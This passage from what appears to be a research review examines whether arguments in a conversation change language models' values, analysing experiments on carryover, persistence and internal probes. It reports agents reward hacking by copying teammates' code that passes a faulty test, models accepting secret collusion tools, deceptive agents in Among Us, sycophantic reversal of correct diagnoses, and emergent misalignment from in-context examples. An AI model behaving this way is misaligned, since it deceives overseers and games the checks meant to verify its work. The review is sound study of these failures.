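The correlation for adjusting confidence held up better, averaging 0.53, but it varied widely between models. In separate conversations, three models had correlations of 0.86 or more, and seven had 0.15 or less. The correlation for stereotypes also held up, but in the wrong direction, with models that more strongly declared an intention to avoid bias making more stereotyped associations. Self-reports can therefore have a stable relationship with behaviour without being sincere. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive match between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations.

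These questionnaires measured attitudes the models already had, whereas the owner's argument produced a new one. The researchers recommend measuring words and behaviour in separate conversations, but that won't work for an attitude formed during a conversation, because it would be lost in the next one.

An experimenter could instead ask for the handbook after each of three versions of the transcript. The first would be the full conversation. The second would keep the owner's arguments but cut the model's admission that it had given privacy too much weight. The third would keep the admission but replace the arguments with small talk. If the handbook permits secret monitoring only when the admission is present, the model is probably matching its own words. If the handbook permits it after the arguments alone, the arguments have affected the model's conduct directly, although the model may still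 be writing what the client seems to want. The experimenter should also ask for the model's opinion and for the handbook in separate copies of the transcript, because a model that has just restated its opinion may write the handbook to match.

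## Does an induced stance carry over to unrelated tasks?

When the owner asks for help with a birthday dinner, the argument about secret monitoring is still in the model's context, and it could affect the plan in three ways. The amount of irrelevant text might make the model worse at planning (*distraction*). The argument might have made the model more agreeable or more callous (*shift of character*). Or the model might apply its new view of privacy to a related part of the dinner, such as filming the guests (*use of the value*).

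| Carryover | Possible effect on the dinner plan | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | The model forgets a guest's allergy | A neutral conversation against no conversation |
| Shift of character | The model praises a restaurant the guests can't afford | An argument that reversed the model's view on another subject against a neutral conversation |
| Use of the value | The model suggests filming the guests without telling them | The argument about monitoring against an argument on another subject |

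A genuine change in one of a model's values should affect only tasks where that value is relevant. Yet experiments on carryover usually follow the persuasion with an unrelated task, such as programming. A model can't apply its view of privacy to a sorting problem, so any effect on its performance must come from distraction, a shift in character, or both.

### Distraction by earlier text

Models can do worse at a task simply because an earlier part of the conversation was about something else. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task switches using five datasets and found that many of the switches significantly reduced performance.

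The size of this effect depends on the baseline. Gupta and Sheth's group compared a conversation about a different task with no conversation at all. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, uses a conversation about the same task as its baseline to isolate the effect of the switch. But earlier examples of the same task can help a model, so a drop from that baseline may be a loss of help rather than harm from the unrelated text. An experiment on persuasion therefore needs two baselines, one with a neutral conversation and one with no conversation.

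### Persuasion followed by coding or web research

In their main experiments, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to change an agent's stance and then gave it an unrelated task. The agent was built on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. It first chose between opposing claims on one of five subjects, such as whether university tenure should stay as it is. It then read one sentence of at most 28 words in favour of the claim it had rejected. In a commitment step, the researchers asked it to say whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words and name one consideration it would apply if the subject came up again. Finally, the agent either wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests or researched a topic on the web, such as ways to help a friend stop smoking.

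The neutral control conversation had the same number of turns, but a message such as a request for a cookie recipe replaced the argument. Another group of agents started the task without any prior conversation.

| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Web research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
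| Web research: domains visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: time (seconds) | 21.4 | 51.0 | 25.2 |
| Coding: size of revisions | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

The main finding is that persuaded agents spent 56% longer on research than agents in the neutral control, 95.9 seconds compared with 61.5. But agents with no earlier conversation took 83.1 seconds, so 21.7 seconds of the 34.4-second difference came from the neutral conversation speeding agents up, and only 12.7 from persuasion slowing them down. Persuaded agents also visited more domains than the neutral control, but no more than agents with no earlier conversation, so that increase comes entirely from the neutral control.

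The coding results are even more lopsided. Agents averaged 25.2 seconds of coding after persuasion, 51.0 after a neutral conversation and 21.4 after no conversation. The gap between the first two groups is therefore not evidence that persuasion speeds up coding. The neutral conversation more than doubled coding time, possibly because the commitment questions made sense after an argument but were confusing after a cookie recipe. Individual runs also varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 82 seconds in the neutral group.

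Another weakness of the web results is that the agents mostly didn't complete the task as instructed. The researchers told them to take information from at least five websites, but the average number of domains was below three in every condition. A more capable model might behave quite differently.

### Did the new belief cause the change?

Agents that rejected the argument also changed how they did their research, which suggests that a new belief did not cause the change. Research took an average of 94.8 seconds in the 491 runs where the agent changed its stance and 97.9 seconds in the 259 where it did not. The two groups made similar numbers of searches (3.2 and 3.0). Reading an argument and answering questions about it seems to have affected the agents whether or not they changed their stance.

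The difference between persuaded agents and the others varied across tests. When the persuasive sentence appealed to evidence, persuaded agents made 5.3 searches and the others made 3.3. The difference went the other way in a smaller test closer to a question of values, where Jeong and colleagues argued with the agent about whether someone may jump the queue at a deli. Persuaded agents then spent 84.1 seconds on research, about the same as agents with no conversation (86.8), while agents that held their position spent 105.3. If a change in belief were causing the change in behavior, the persuaded agents should have been the ones to differ from agents with no conversation. None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of persuasion, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign agents to be persuaded. Whatever made an agent hold its position may also have affected how it searched.

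The size of the effect also did not depend on how easily agents changed their minds. The researchers measured susceptibility as the share of trials in which a changed stance survived eight unrelated questions. They did this for each combination of persuasion tactic and *persona prompt*, a short description of the agent's style. Susceptibility did not reliably predict the change in any measure of coding or research (p-values from 0.083 to 0.854). However, for GPT-4.1 nano it varied only from 61% to 75%, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The result doesn't support the belief-based account, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

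The quality of the final reports is slightly better evidence for an effect of belief. A second model scored the reports from 1 to 5. Compared with reports from agents that had no conversation, those from persuaded agents scored 0.20 points lower overall, those from unpersuaded agents 0.10 points lower, and those from the neutral control 0.13 points higher. These differences are small, and they have the same problem that agents weren't randomly assigned to be persuaded.

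Jeong and colleagues attribute the changes in behaviour to persuasion rather than to irrelevant context. Their comparison shows that the content of the earlier conversation matters. But a sentence about tenure differs from a request for a recipe in subject and tone, and it contradicts the agent as well as promoting a new view. A better control would argue, at the same length, for the view the agent already held. That would keep the subject and argumentative style without promoting a new view.

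### Writing the belief into the prompt

In a follow-up, Jeong and colleagues wrote the belief into the prompt instead of persuading the agent. They told the agent that it believed a claim, that it had seen the claim but didn't believe it, or that it had formed no view. They ran each version 250 times on web research.

| Average per run | Neutral | Disbelief | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 102.7 | 103.6 | 90.6 |
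| Searches | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Different pages visited | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Domains visited | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Agents made fewer searches and visited fewer pages when told that they believed the claim than when told that they didn't. The differences in time spent and number of domains visited were too small to distinguish from chance.

However, the prompt also included an instruction to act consistently with the belief during the next task and let it influence how the agent framed issues and weighed tradeoffs. An agent could follow that instruction without holding the belief. The disbelief version contained a parallel instruction and had almost no effect, so an instruction to act on an attitude isn't enough to explain the result. But applying a view on Mars colonies to research on smoking is a strange assignment, and it may be stranger for a claim the agent is supposed to accept than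 for one it is supposed to reject. To separate the effect of the belief from that of the instruction, an experimenter would need a version that stated the belief and gave the task without the instruction.

The direction of the effect also makes it hard to use this follow-up to explain the first experiment. Agents made more searches after persuasion than after a neutral conversation, but fewer when the prompt gave them a belief than when it left them neutral. If persuasion worked by producing a belief, it should also have reduced searching.

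### Bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Examples of bad behaviour have much larger effects on unrelated tasks. In *emergent misalignment*, a narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions, as it did in the models trained to write insecure code. Examples in the context can also cause this.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, then asked it unrelated questions about subjects such as philosophy and creative writing. When the advice appeared as earlier questions and answers for the model to continue, 28.6% of its replies were misaligned after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples. When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, the figures were 1.1% and 1.4%. In one case, a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad,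 and the model that had seen the advice in question-and-answer format recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

In a part of the study closer to an ordinary chat, the researchers placed the harmful answers in the conversation history as the model's own earlier replies and then asked a new question. Without a request to continue in the same way, between 0% and 4.8% of replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 were misaligned. With a request to keep the same style, attitude and decision rule, the rate was 46% to 52% for Gemini and 19% to 35% for Grok. The owner makes no such request before turning to the dinner, so a single concession about monitoring is unlikely to change the model's character much in this way.

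Even the large effects may not involve a change of character. Liu and colleagues point out that a model could produce the same pattern just by following instructions, because obeying a request to continue harmful behaviour means behaving harmfully. When they combined the request with safe examples, no replies were misaligned. With financial advice, about 40% of replies were misaligned after two to eight examples, but only 8% after 64, as the model refused more often. Bigelow and colleagues' formula instead predicts that each further example should strengthen a persona. But the financial-advice test used only one set of examples, so the drop may be due to which examples were added rather than how many.

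GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. For these models, the researchers collected only 32 replies per condition, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Still, recent models clearly do not all share Gemini 3.1 Pro's susceptibility.

### Harmless facts about a harmful person

Harmless examples can change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the context of Llama 3.3 70B with innocuous biographical questions and answers that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. After about six of them, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. A second model scored the alignment of its answers to five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and the average fell from about 92 to 53 out of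 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from about 91 to 74.

Nothing in the context recommended a political view, so this is a clear case of a shift in character. The model inferred who was speaking and took the other traits from what it already knew about that person. This seems to require a recognisable person. Training a model on archaic bird names gave it nineteenth-century opinions, but Berczi and colleagues found essentially no change when they put up to 90 such examples in the context. Lists of German cities or Israeli dishes had essentially no effect either.

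Conceding that secret office monitoring is acceptable does little to identify the speaker, because many kinds of people hold that opinion. In this respect the opinion is more like a list of bird names than a biography. How the speaker concedes may be more informative, since giving way when someone insists without offering an argument suggests the agreeable adviser described earlier.

When a reader suggested that the models were only role-playing, Berczi's group largely agreed. Their models often recognised that the user wanted them to adopt a persona and tried to work out which one. The group also found that the persona could depend on formatting. If the context put tags around the Hitler facts but not around ordinary assistant answers, the model played Hitler mainly when the next question also had tags. A carryover effect that depends on tags in this way falls well short of a lasting change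 in the model's values.

### Side effects of prompts and training

Fine-tuning also has side effects on traits it wasn't meant to change. Hunter and colleagues tested whether these can be used to predict the side effects of a conversation. They tried to increase each of 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, in four ways: a system prompt, eight examples in the context, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. With every method, side effects were typically about a quarter the size of the intended change, and larger intended changes had larger side effects.

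This makes a large carryover from one opinion unlikely. Each method in the study directly targeted a broad trait, while the owner argued about a single policy. If the argument only slightly shifted the model's general regard for privacy, a shift a quarter that size in another trait would be hard to detect in a dinner plan.

The side effects also depended on the method. Examples in the context and fine-tuning had similar side effects in the version of Qwen3.5-9B without post-training, but not in the post-trained version (a correlation of 0.16). Noise partly explains the low correlation, because the examples failed to produce 6 of the 24 traits in the post-trained version, and the researchers excluded those. But the pattern in that version isn't random, since its in-context side effects correlated at 0.54 with those in the other version. Post-training may have given the model an assistant character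 firm enough that it treats the eight examples as a format to copy, while the version without post-training treats them as evidence about who is speaking. The experiment doesn't test this idea. The side effects of system prompts were closer to those of fine-tuning (0.58), perhaps because system prompts describe the assistant explicitly.

Some side effects had little to do with the trait that Hunter and colleagues were trying to produce. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on data designed to bring out no particular trait moved traits about half as far as the typical side effect. Fine-tuning of almost any kind also tended to move the model back towards its state before post-training. Training experiments need a neutral control, as conversation experiments do, because an experimenter who trained the model only on cooperation might otherwise attribute all of these changes to that training.

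### Cheating learned from teammates

The strongest evidence that a recent model can carry behaviour picked up in a conversation over to a new task comes from a study of cheating rather than argument. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Agents could also read a record of teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In this study, *reward hacking* (getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking) meant writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

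Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference of 38 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 52 if the two groups are treated as independent samples.

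The second problem was new but closely related to the first. It was another programming exercise with a faulty test, so the same trick worked again. The first problem was also still in the conversation, including the teammate's code and, in most cases, the agent's own cheating. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the carryover therefore seems to depend on having the earlier conversation in the context, as any change must when the model's weights stay the same.

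There are at least three explanations for the carry-over. The agents may have learned a method for passing faulty tests, concluded that cheating was allowed, or become less scrupulous. Some evidence favours the second explanation. When lone agents with no cheat to copy were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such message. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But most agents copied cheats labelled "rejected", which suggests that having a working method mattered too.

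An agent that comes to believe a rule isn't enforced may still care about following rules as much as before. To find out whether the agents had become less scrupulous, Vaid would have needed to test them with a different temptation, such as an expense claim that nobody would check. If agents that had copied a cheat also padded the claim, neither the coding trick nor the acceptance label would explain the padding.

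Agents don't seem to have cheated on the first problem mainly to stay consistent with their own past behaviour. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. On questionnaires, by contrast, a model's own answers in the context strongly affected what it did next.

The effect also varied between models and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second, perhaps because the networks never labelled a cheat as accepted. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that cheating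 passes between agents, and that small open models can induce it in stronger commercial ones. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model in that study copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so resistance may depend on the set-up as much as on the developer.

### Testing for the specific value

None of these experiments isolates use of the value. The persuasion experiment used tasks to which the opinions didn't apply, and the cheating experiment used a second task so similar to the first that a trick or a perceived permission could explain the result. To separate the kinds of carryover in the owner's chat, an experimenter could give the same dinner request after four different histories: no conversation, a neutral one, an argument that reverses the model's opinion on university tenure, and the argument about monitoring. If T is the share of dinner plans with some feature, then

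T(monitoring) − T(none) = [T(neutral) − T(none)] + [T(tenure) − T(neutral)] + [T(monitoring) − T(tenure)].

The first bracket estimates the effect of distraction, the second the effect of having been argued out of an opinion, and the third any effect specific to the argument about monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model suggests secretly filming the guests in 5% of plans with no conversation, 6% after a neutral one, 10% after the argument about tenure and 25% after the argument about monitoring. Then 15 of the 20 extra percentage points are specific to monitoring. If the value is responsible, the third bracket should be close to zero for features that don't involve privacy, such as the length of the menu. Jeong and colleagues had most of what this comparison requires, including online privacy as one of their five subjects, but they averaged their results across all five.

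The dinner also rules out the owner's claims about the thief as an explanation, because nobody at the party has leaked a client list.

The third bracket could still contain a shift of character, because an argument for secret monitoring may lead the model to answer like an adviser who usually sides with employers. The experimenter could check this with two further requests, one about a parent who wants to read a teenager's messages and one about whether a firm should cut holiday pay. If the model now gave privacy less weight, it would be more likely to side with the parent but no more likely to support the pay cut. If it became more likely to support the pay cut but judged the parent as before, the argument would have made it favor employers more without changing how much weight it gave privacy.

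## Does the new stance last once the pressure stops?

Suppose the owner's model still approves of secret monitoring twenty messages after the argument. This shows that the stance lasts without pressure only if the arguing stopped, for example because the owner changed the subject to the birthday dinner. The argument would then still be in the transcript, but nothing would be adding to it. If the owner kept arguing, the pressure never stopped. If a colleague joined the chat and argued for privacy, the stance was tested against opposing pressure instead. Researchers use words like "persistence" for more than one of these situations.

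### While the pressure continues

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested models on 308 medical cases with five possible answers each. In one experiment, for each case GPT-4o had answered correctly, a user told it that it was wrong, repeating the same message for ten rounds. The message had five versions. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

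| Repeated message | Answer changed at least once | Wrong in the last round | Changed cases still wrong at the end | Switches per changed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | 22.7% | 13.4% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Disagreement from a physician | 9.7% | 6.9% | 71% | 2.9 |
| Disagreement from a senior physician | 8.3% | 6.0% | 72% | 3.7 |
| Disagreement that other physicians support | 15.7% | 13.9% | 89% | 1.9 |
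| A particular wrong answer | 16.0% | 15.9% | 99% | 1.1 |

Zhu and colleagues call the changes under bare disagreement short-lived, because GPT-4o spent an average of only 1.03 rounds away from its original answer. But that average includes the 77% of cases in which it never changed its answer. In the other cases, it spent about 4.5 rounds away and switched about four times, which is more like going back and forth than a brief lapse. When the user named a wrong answer, GPT-4o typically switched once, around the fifth round, and kept the new answer.

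This difference may have little to do with how firmly GPT-4o accepted an answer. "I believe you are wrong" disputes whatever answer the model gave last, so if GPT-4o changes its answer, the next such message presses it to change again. A message that names answer B still supports B after the model has adopted it. This can't be the whole explanation, because most changes also lasted when the user claimed that other physicians agreed with them but didn't name an answer. In that version, however, the user referred to "my conclusion", which implies one fixed answer.

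The user never stopped applying pressure, so the experiment can't show whether any of these answers would have lasted after a change of subject. It also tested an old model on medical facts.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested how continued pressure affects a moral choice. In 20 separate sequences, each model received ten consecutive offers of a secret tool for colluding with a competitor. When the offers were neutral, as a control for repetition, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 always accepted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offers included increasingly forceful moral arguments against accepting, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 40%, while Gemini and DeepSeek kept accepting. Claude kept refusing when given strategic arguments for accepting.

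Since repetition alone changed nothing, the arguments probably caused GPT-4.1's shift. But every offer in the pressured sequence came with a stronger argument than the last. GPT-4.1 might have gone back to colluding if an eleventh offer had been neutral.

### After the pressure stops

Jeong and colleagues also measured whether the new stance lasted. They used 56 pairs of opposing claims with no objectively correct answer. An agent chose a side, read a persuasive message or a control message, and chose again. It then answered eight unrelated questions before choosing a third time. A change *persisted* if the agent kept its new side on the third choice, and *faded* if it went back.

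| Model and tactic | Persisted | Faded | No change | Persisted, among runs that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, no tactic | 51.5% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, authority | 69.4% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, evidence | 68.4% | 20.9% | 10.7% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, no tactic | 32.7% | 5.6% | 61.7% | 85% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, authority | 43.9% | 6.6% | 49.5% | 87% |
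| Mistral Nemo 12B, evidence | 45.9% | 3.1% | 51.0% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tactic | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, authority | 75.0% | 0.5% | 24.5% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, evidence | 80.6% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 100% |

How easily a model changes sides is a poor predictor of how long the change lasts. Mistral Nemo changed sides least often but kept about nine in ten of its changes. GPT-4.1 nano changed sides in around 90% of runs when the message appealed to authority or evidence, then returned to its original side in about a quarter of those runs.

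Appeals to authority seem to have made GPT-4.1 nano's changed answers more likely to last. The published percentages are consistent with 196 runs per row, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 22 points for the difference between 64% and 77%. This assumes the runs are independent, but the same claims recur. Authority also changed the answer in more runs, so the two percentages describe partly different sets of runs.

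GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance in 80% of runs without any persuasive tactic, and 51.5% of runs ended in a lasting change. An appeal to authority raised the rate of lasting change to 69.4%, an increase of about 18 points. Attributing the full 69.4% to authority would make its effect look almost four times as large as it was.

The tactics made Llama 3.1 8B *less* likely to change, which is even stranger. Jeong and colleagues don't suggest a cause in their discussion of the results. Something in the control procedure is a more likely cause than random answering or a habit of switching whenever someone repeats the question. In the coding and web research experiments, even agents that had read a neutral message had to commit to the opposing stance. If the no-tactic runs included that step, Llama may have simply followed the instruction, and an actual argument may have given it something to disagree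 with. The other two explanations don't fit the results, because a model that chose at random each time would fade as often as it persisted, and a model that switched at each repetition would have switched back the third time.

The eight unrelated questions also don't remove the persuasive message from the context. The agent's second answer seems to remain there too, so the agent can simply repeat it. The log-odds formula allows for dilution by neutral text, which is consistent with GPT-4.1 nano's reversions but not with the fact that Llama almost never reverts.

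In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested persistence over a much longer conversation. In the first turn, they told Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 32B to answer as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, the welfare of people close to them. They then asked 100 questions from a values questionnaire without repeating the instruction. They ran each condition 50 times and shuffled the questions, so blander questions towards the end can't explain a trend.

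Both the assigned support for others' welfare and the assigned rejection of it drifted towards neutral over the conversation, and the rejection faded slightly faster. Answering in the assigned role early on was evidently not enough to sustain it. But the models were instructed to play a character rather than given an argument, so the drift may show them dropping the role. It is also unclear what they were returning to, because a model that ordinarily leans towards benevolence should return to that leaning, not to neutral. Asking the same 100 questions without the instruction would show whether long questionnaires push all answers towards neutral.

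### Relapse in a game of deception

The closest thing to a test of values is a 2026 study, *Persuaded but Not Aligned*, in which models played Among Us, a game where hidden impostors sabotage a crew and lie to avoid discovery. The researchers gave agents deceptive goals, exposed them to moral arguments for cooperating, and later observed them under neutral prompts that didn't explicitly tell them how to behave. While 69% of the agents accepted the moral argument in words, only 46% kept cooperating after the pressure stopped. Almost all the agents whose words and later behavior differed had agreed and then relapsed, so about two-thirds of those that agreed (46/69) kept cooperating.

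Whether the 23-point gap measures surface compliance depends on whether the original deceptive goal was still in the prompt, which is unclear from the abstract. "Neutral" could describe a prompt with no goal at all, or one that kept the impostor's role without any instruction about cooperation. If the prompt kept the role, the agents that relapsed were following their instructions again once the competing message had ended.

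*Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception* describes a similar environment in which models such as Llama 3.3 70B lie without being told to, after reading only the game's rules and objectives. An agent therefore has a reason to deceive for as long as it has the impostor's rules.

The researchers also tried persuading agents to behave worse, and in that direction what the agents said accurately predicted what they later did. Models might hold good values less firmly than bad ones, but the game could also explain the difference. An impostor wins by deceiving, so playing would undo a conversion to honesty and reinforce a conversion to deceit, even in agents with no leaning either way. Testing the agents in a version of the game where cooperation wins would distinguish between the two explanations. The 46% also needs a comparison with agents that heard no moral argument, since some agents might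 cooperate under neutral prompts anyway.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports a similar loss when models were influenced by other players' behavior rather than by argument. Models cooperated more in a repeated investment game when a fifth of the players were reliably cooperative, but this mostly had no effect on how much they invested in a one-off game afterwards. The study concludes that the models had largely complied with their surroundings. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, because it invested more in the one-off game if it had earlier played in public alongside cooperative agents.

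However, a one-off game changes the player's incentives as well as who they play with. Nobody can return a favour or retaliate in a later round, so a player who valued cooperation as much as before would have less reason to invest.

### Was the stance there from the start?

A view that persists after the subject changes may not have come from the conversation. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The models described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal, and the researchers counted recurring themes such as shame and fear of replacement. Nobody argued for these themes, so the study doesn't test persuasion, but it includes a control that persuasion experiments need.

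The model could see the whole conversation in half of 200 sessions and received each question in a fresh chat in the other half. First answers contained an average of 2.33 themes in both conditions. Over a whole session, the fresh chats scored 96.4% as high as the continuous conversations on the researchers' index of these themes. The sessions also included unrelated requests, such as for a recipe. On the first therapy question after these requests, the fresh chats contained 75.2% as many themes as the continuous conversations.

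That 75.2% measures how much the therapy question brings out by itself, since the fresh chats contained neither the earlier story nor the recipe. Only the remaining quarter can be due to the transcript. The transcript made a clear difference at that point for ChatGPT and Grok, and almost none for Gemini. An experimenter who had run only the continuous conversations might have counted everything that reappeared after the change of subject as persistence.

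Themes from the story also appeared in replies to unrelated requests. This happened in 0% to 61% of sessions, depending on the model and experiment, although the models still fully answered 86% of those requests.

### When contrary arguments follow

In another 100 sessions, Khadangi and colleagues interrupted some of the conversations after the fifth question. One kind of interruption contradicted the model, replacing its emotional account with a technical one. The themes then rose by 0.13 per answer, which is within the range of chance. Another kind told the model not to treat its earlier self-descriptions as factual memories and to answer the remaining questions afresh. The themes then fell by 0.67 per answer (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.94), although the whole transcript was still in the model's context. Much of that fall came from Gemini.

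So permission to start again had more effect than a rebuttal. But the rebuttal was a poor test of resistance, because it mentioned punishment and training and may have prompted the themes it denied. The therapist also kept asking questions that invited those themes, and the rebuttal went against what these models say by default in that setting. Contrary arguments would work more easily in the owner's chat, because they would push the model back to where it started.

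Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, varied this starting point by pushing three open models towards a value, either with a system prompt or by steering their activations. A second model, playing the user, then pressed for the same value or its opposite over ten turns. The scenarios set self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. After each reply, a linear probe scored both values from the model's activations, and the researchers subtracted the score for security or power from the score for its opposite. A positive result therefore means the model leaned towards self-direction or universalism, as all three models did when left alone.

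When the system prompt called for self-direction and the user pressed for security, the assigned value often receded towards the user's:

- Qwen3 14B scored 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on.
- Llama 3.1 70B declined steadily from 1.13 to 0.40.
- Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83 throughout.

An average over the ten turns would have hidden Qwen's early collapse, though the user didn't cause all of it. Between the first and last turns, Qwen's score fell by 1.96 in these conversations, by 1.18 when the user pressed for security and there was no system prompt, and by 0.87 when nobody pushed in either direction. Every conversation on a given scenario opened with the same message, which drew an unusually strong statement of values from Qwen, and its score then fell whether or not anyone pushed.

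A model can also move away from a promoted value before the pressure stops. When both the system prompt and the user pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power, its score moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and was back on the side of universalism by the seventh. The log-odds formula predicts that each further message in favour strengthens a stance, so this reversal suggests that a model can return to its default for reasons the formula leaves out.

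Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias usually determines the outcome, because the value it already favoured scored higher in 39 of 48 comparisons where the system prompt or steering pushed one way and the user pushed the other. The count is less decisive than it sounds, because it records only which value scored higher on average, and the favoured value started ahead. If a user lowered a score from 1.0 to 0.3, the favoured value would still count as the winner.

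Steering the activations slowed the return to the default in some conditions, but it also made the replies less readable. For example, when the researchers steered Qwen towards security and the user pressed in the same direction, its replies scored 25 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 80 with user pressure alone. A steady probe score is weak evidence of a lasting value when the model is repeating itself in a loop.

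### Why lasting is not the same as depth

Results from Llama 3.1 8B show that persistence can be weak evidence of genuine value change. The model changed its stance in most of the runs that used no persuasive tactic, then kept 99% of those changes through eight unrelated questions. If all those changes were shallow, and shallow changes after a real argument last equally well, then a stance is at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as likely to last after genuine change as after surface compliance. The limit is about 1.2 for Mistral Nemo and about 1.6 for GPT-4.1 nano. Likewise, the owner's model could keep approving of secret monitoring throughout the dinner planning because its earlier concession is still in the conversation for it to copy.

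Reversion is just as ambiguous, because giving up a view can be the right response to a good reason. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its wrong diagnoses when a user supplied the right answer with a valid explanation. It also abandoned 31.2% of its right diagnoses when the explanation was plausible but made up, which is far too many. Still, we wouldn't say that GPT-4o had only pretended to hold the diagnoses it corrected. Similarly, a model that sincerely came to support secret monitoring should still be open to hearing that its new view was a mistake.

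Why the model reverts is more informative than whether it does. After the dinner planning, the owner could report in one copy of the chat that the police have caught the thief, who never worked for the firm. In another copy, the owner could say only, "I'm having second thoughts about the monitoring." A model that had accepted the argument about the thief should withdraw its approval after the news but defend it against the second thoughts. A model that had only been agreeing with the owner would withdraw it after the second thoughts alone. Even the first pattern would not show whether the model had come to care less about privacy or had only believed what the owner said about the thief.

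## Do the model's internal representations change along with its words?

Any new answer involves some change in a model's activations, so when the owner's model writes that secret monitoring is acceptable, it matters how far the change extends. A model that was only complying might still represent its first answer internally while writing the second. A change in how it represents secret monitoring would mean that the argument had affected more than the model's wording.

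### Scoring both answers to a question

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They collected yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and had a language model rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. This gave them equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by favoring "no".

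The researchers put each question into the chat twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as the assistant's reply and once with "No", and recorded Gemma's activations while it processed that one word. This gave them activations for both answers, including the one Gemma would not have given itself.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer was true. It learned from 90% of a set of generic questions about basic science and the model's identity, and they tested it on the other 10%. Let φ(q, a) be the classifier's score for answer a to question q, which is higher when the answer looks more factual. The *margin* for a set of questions Q is

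margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over every q in Q,

where a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one. The margin is positive when true answers score higher and negative when false answers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2 before a conversation, and that they score −3 and 1 afterwards. The question's contribution to the margin falls from 5 to −4. A change that moved both scores equally would cancel out.

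### Opposite day

The first version of the classifier was trained only on questions with no other context. The researchers then told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. After that, the classifier scored false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. A direction fitted to ethical questions reversed in the same way, and both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B.

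A classifier fitted to ordinary questions may detect the answer the assistant is expected to give instead of the true one, because the two are normally the same. On opposite day they differ, so the classifier's output does not show that Gemma changed its mind about sound or ethics.

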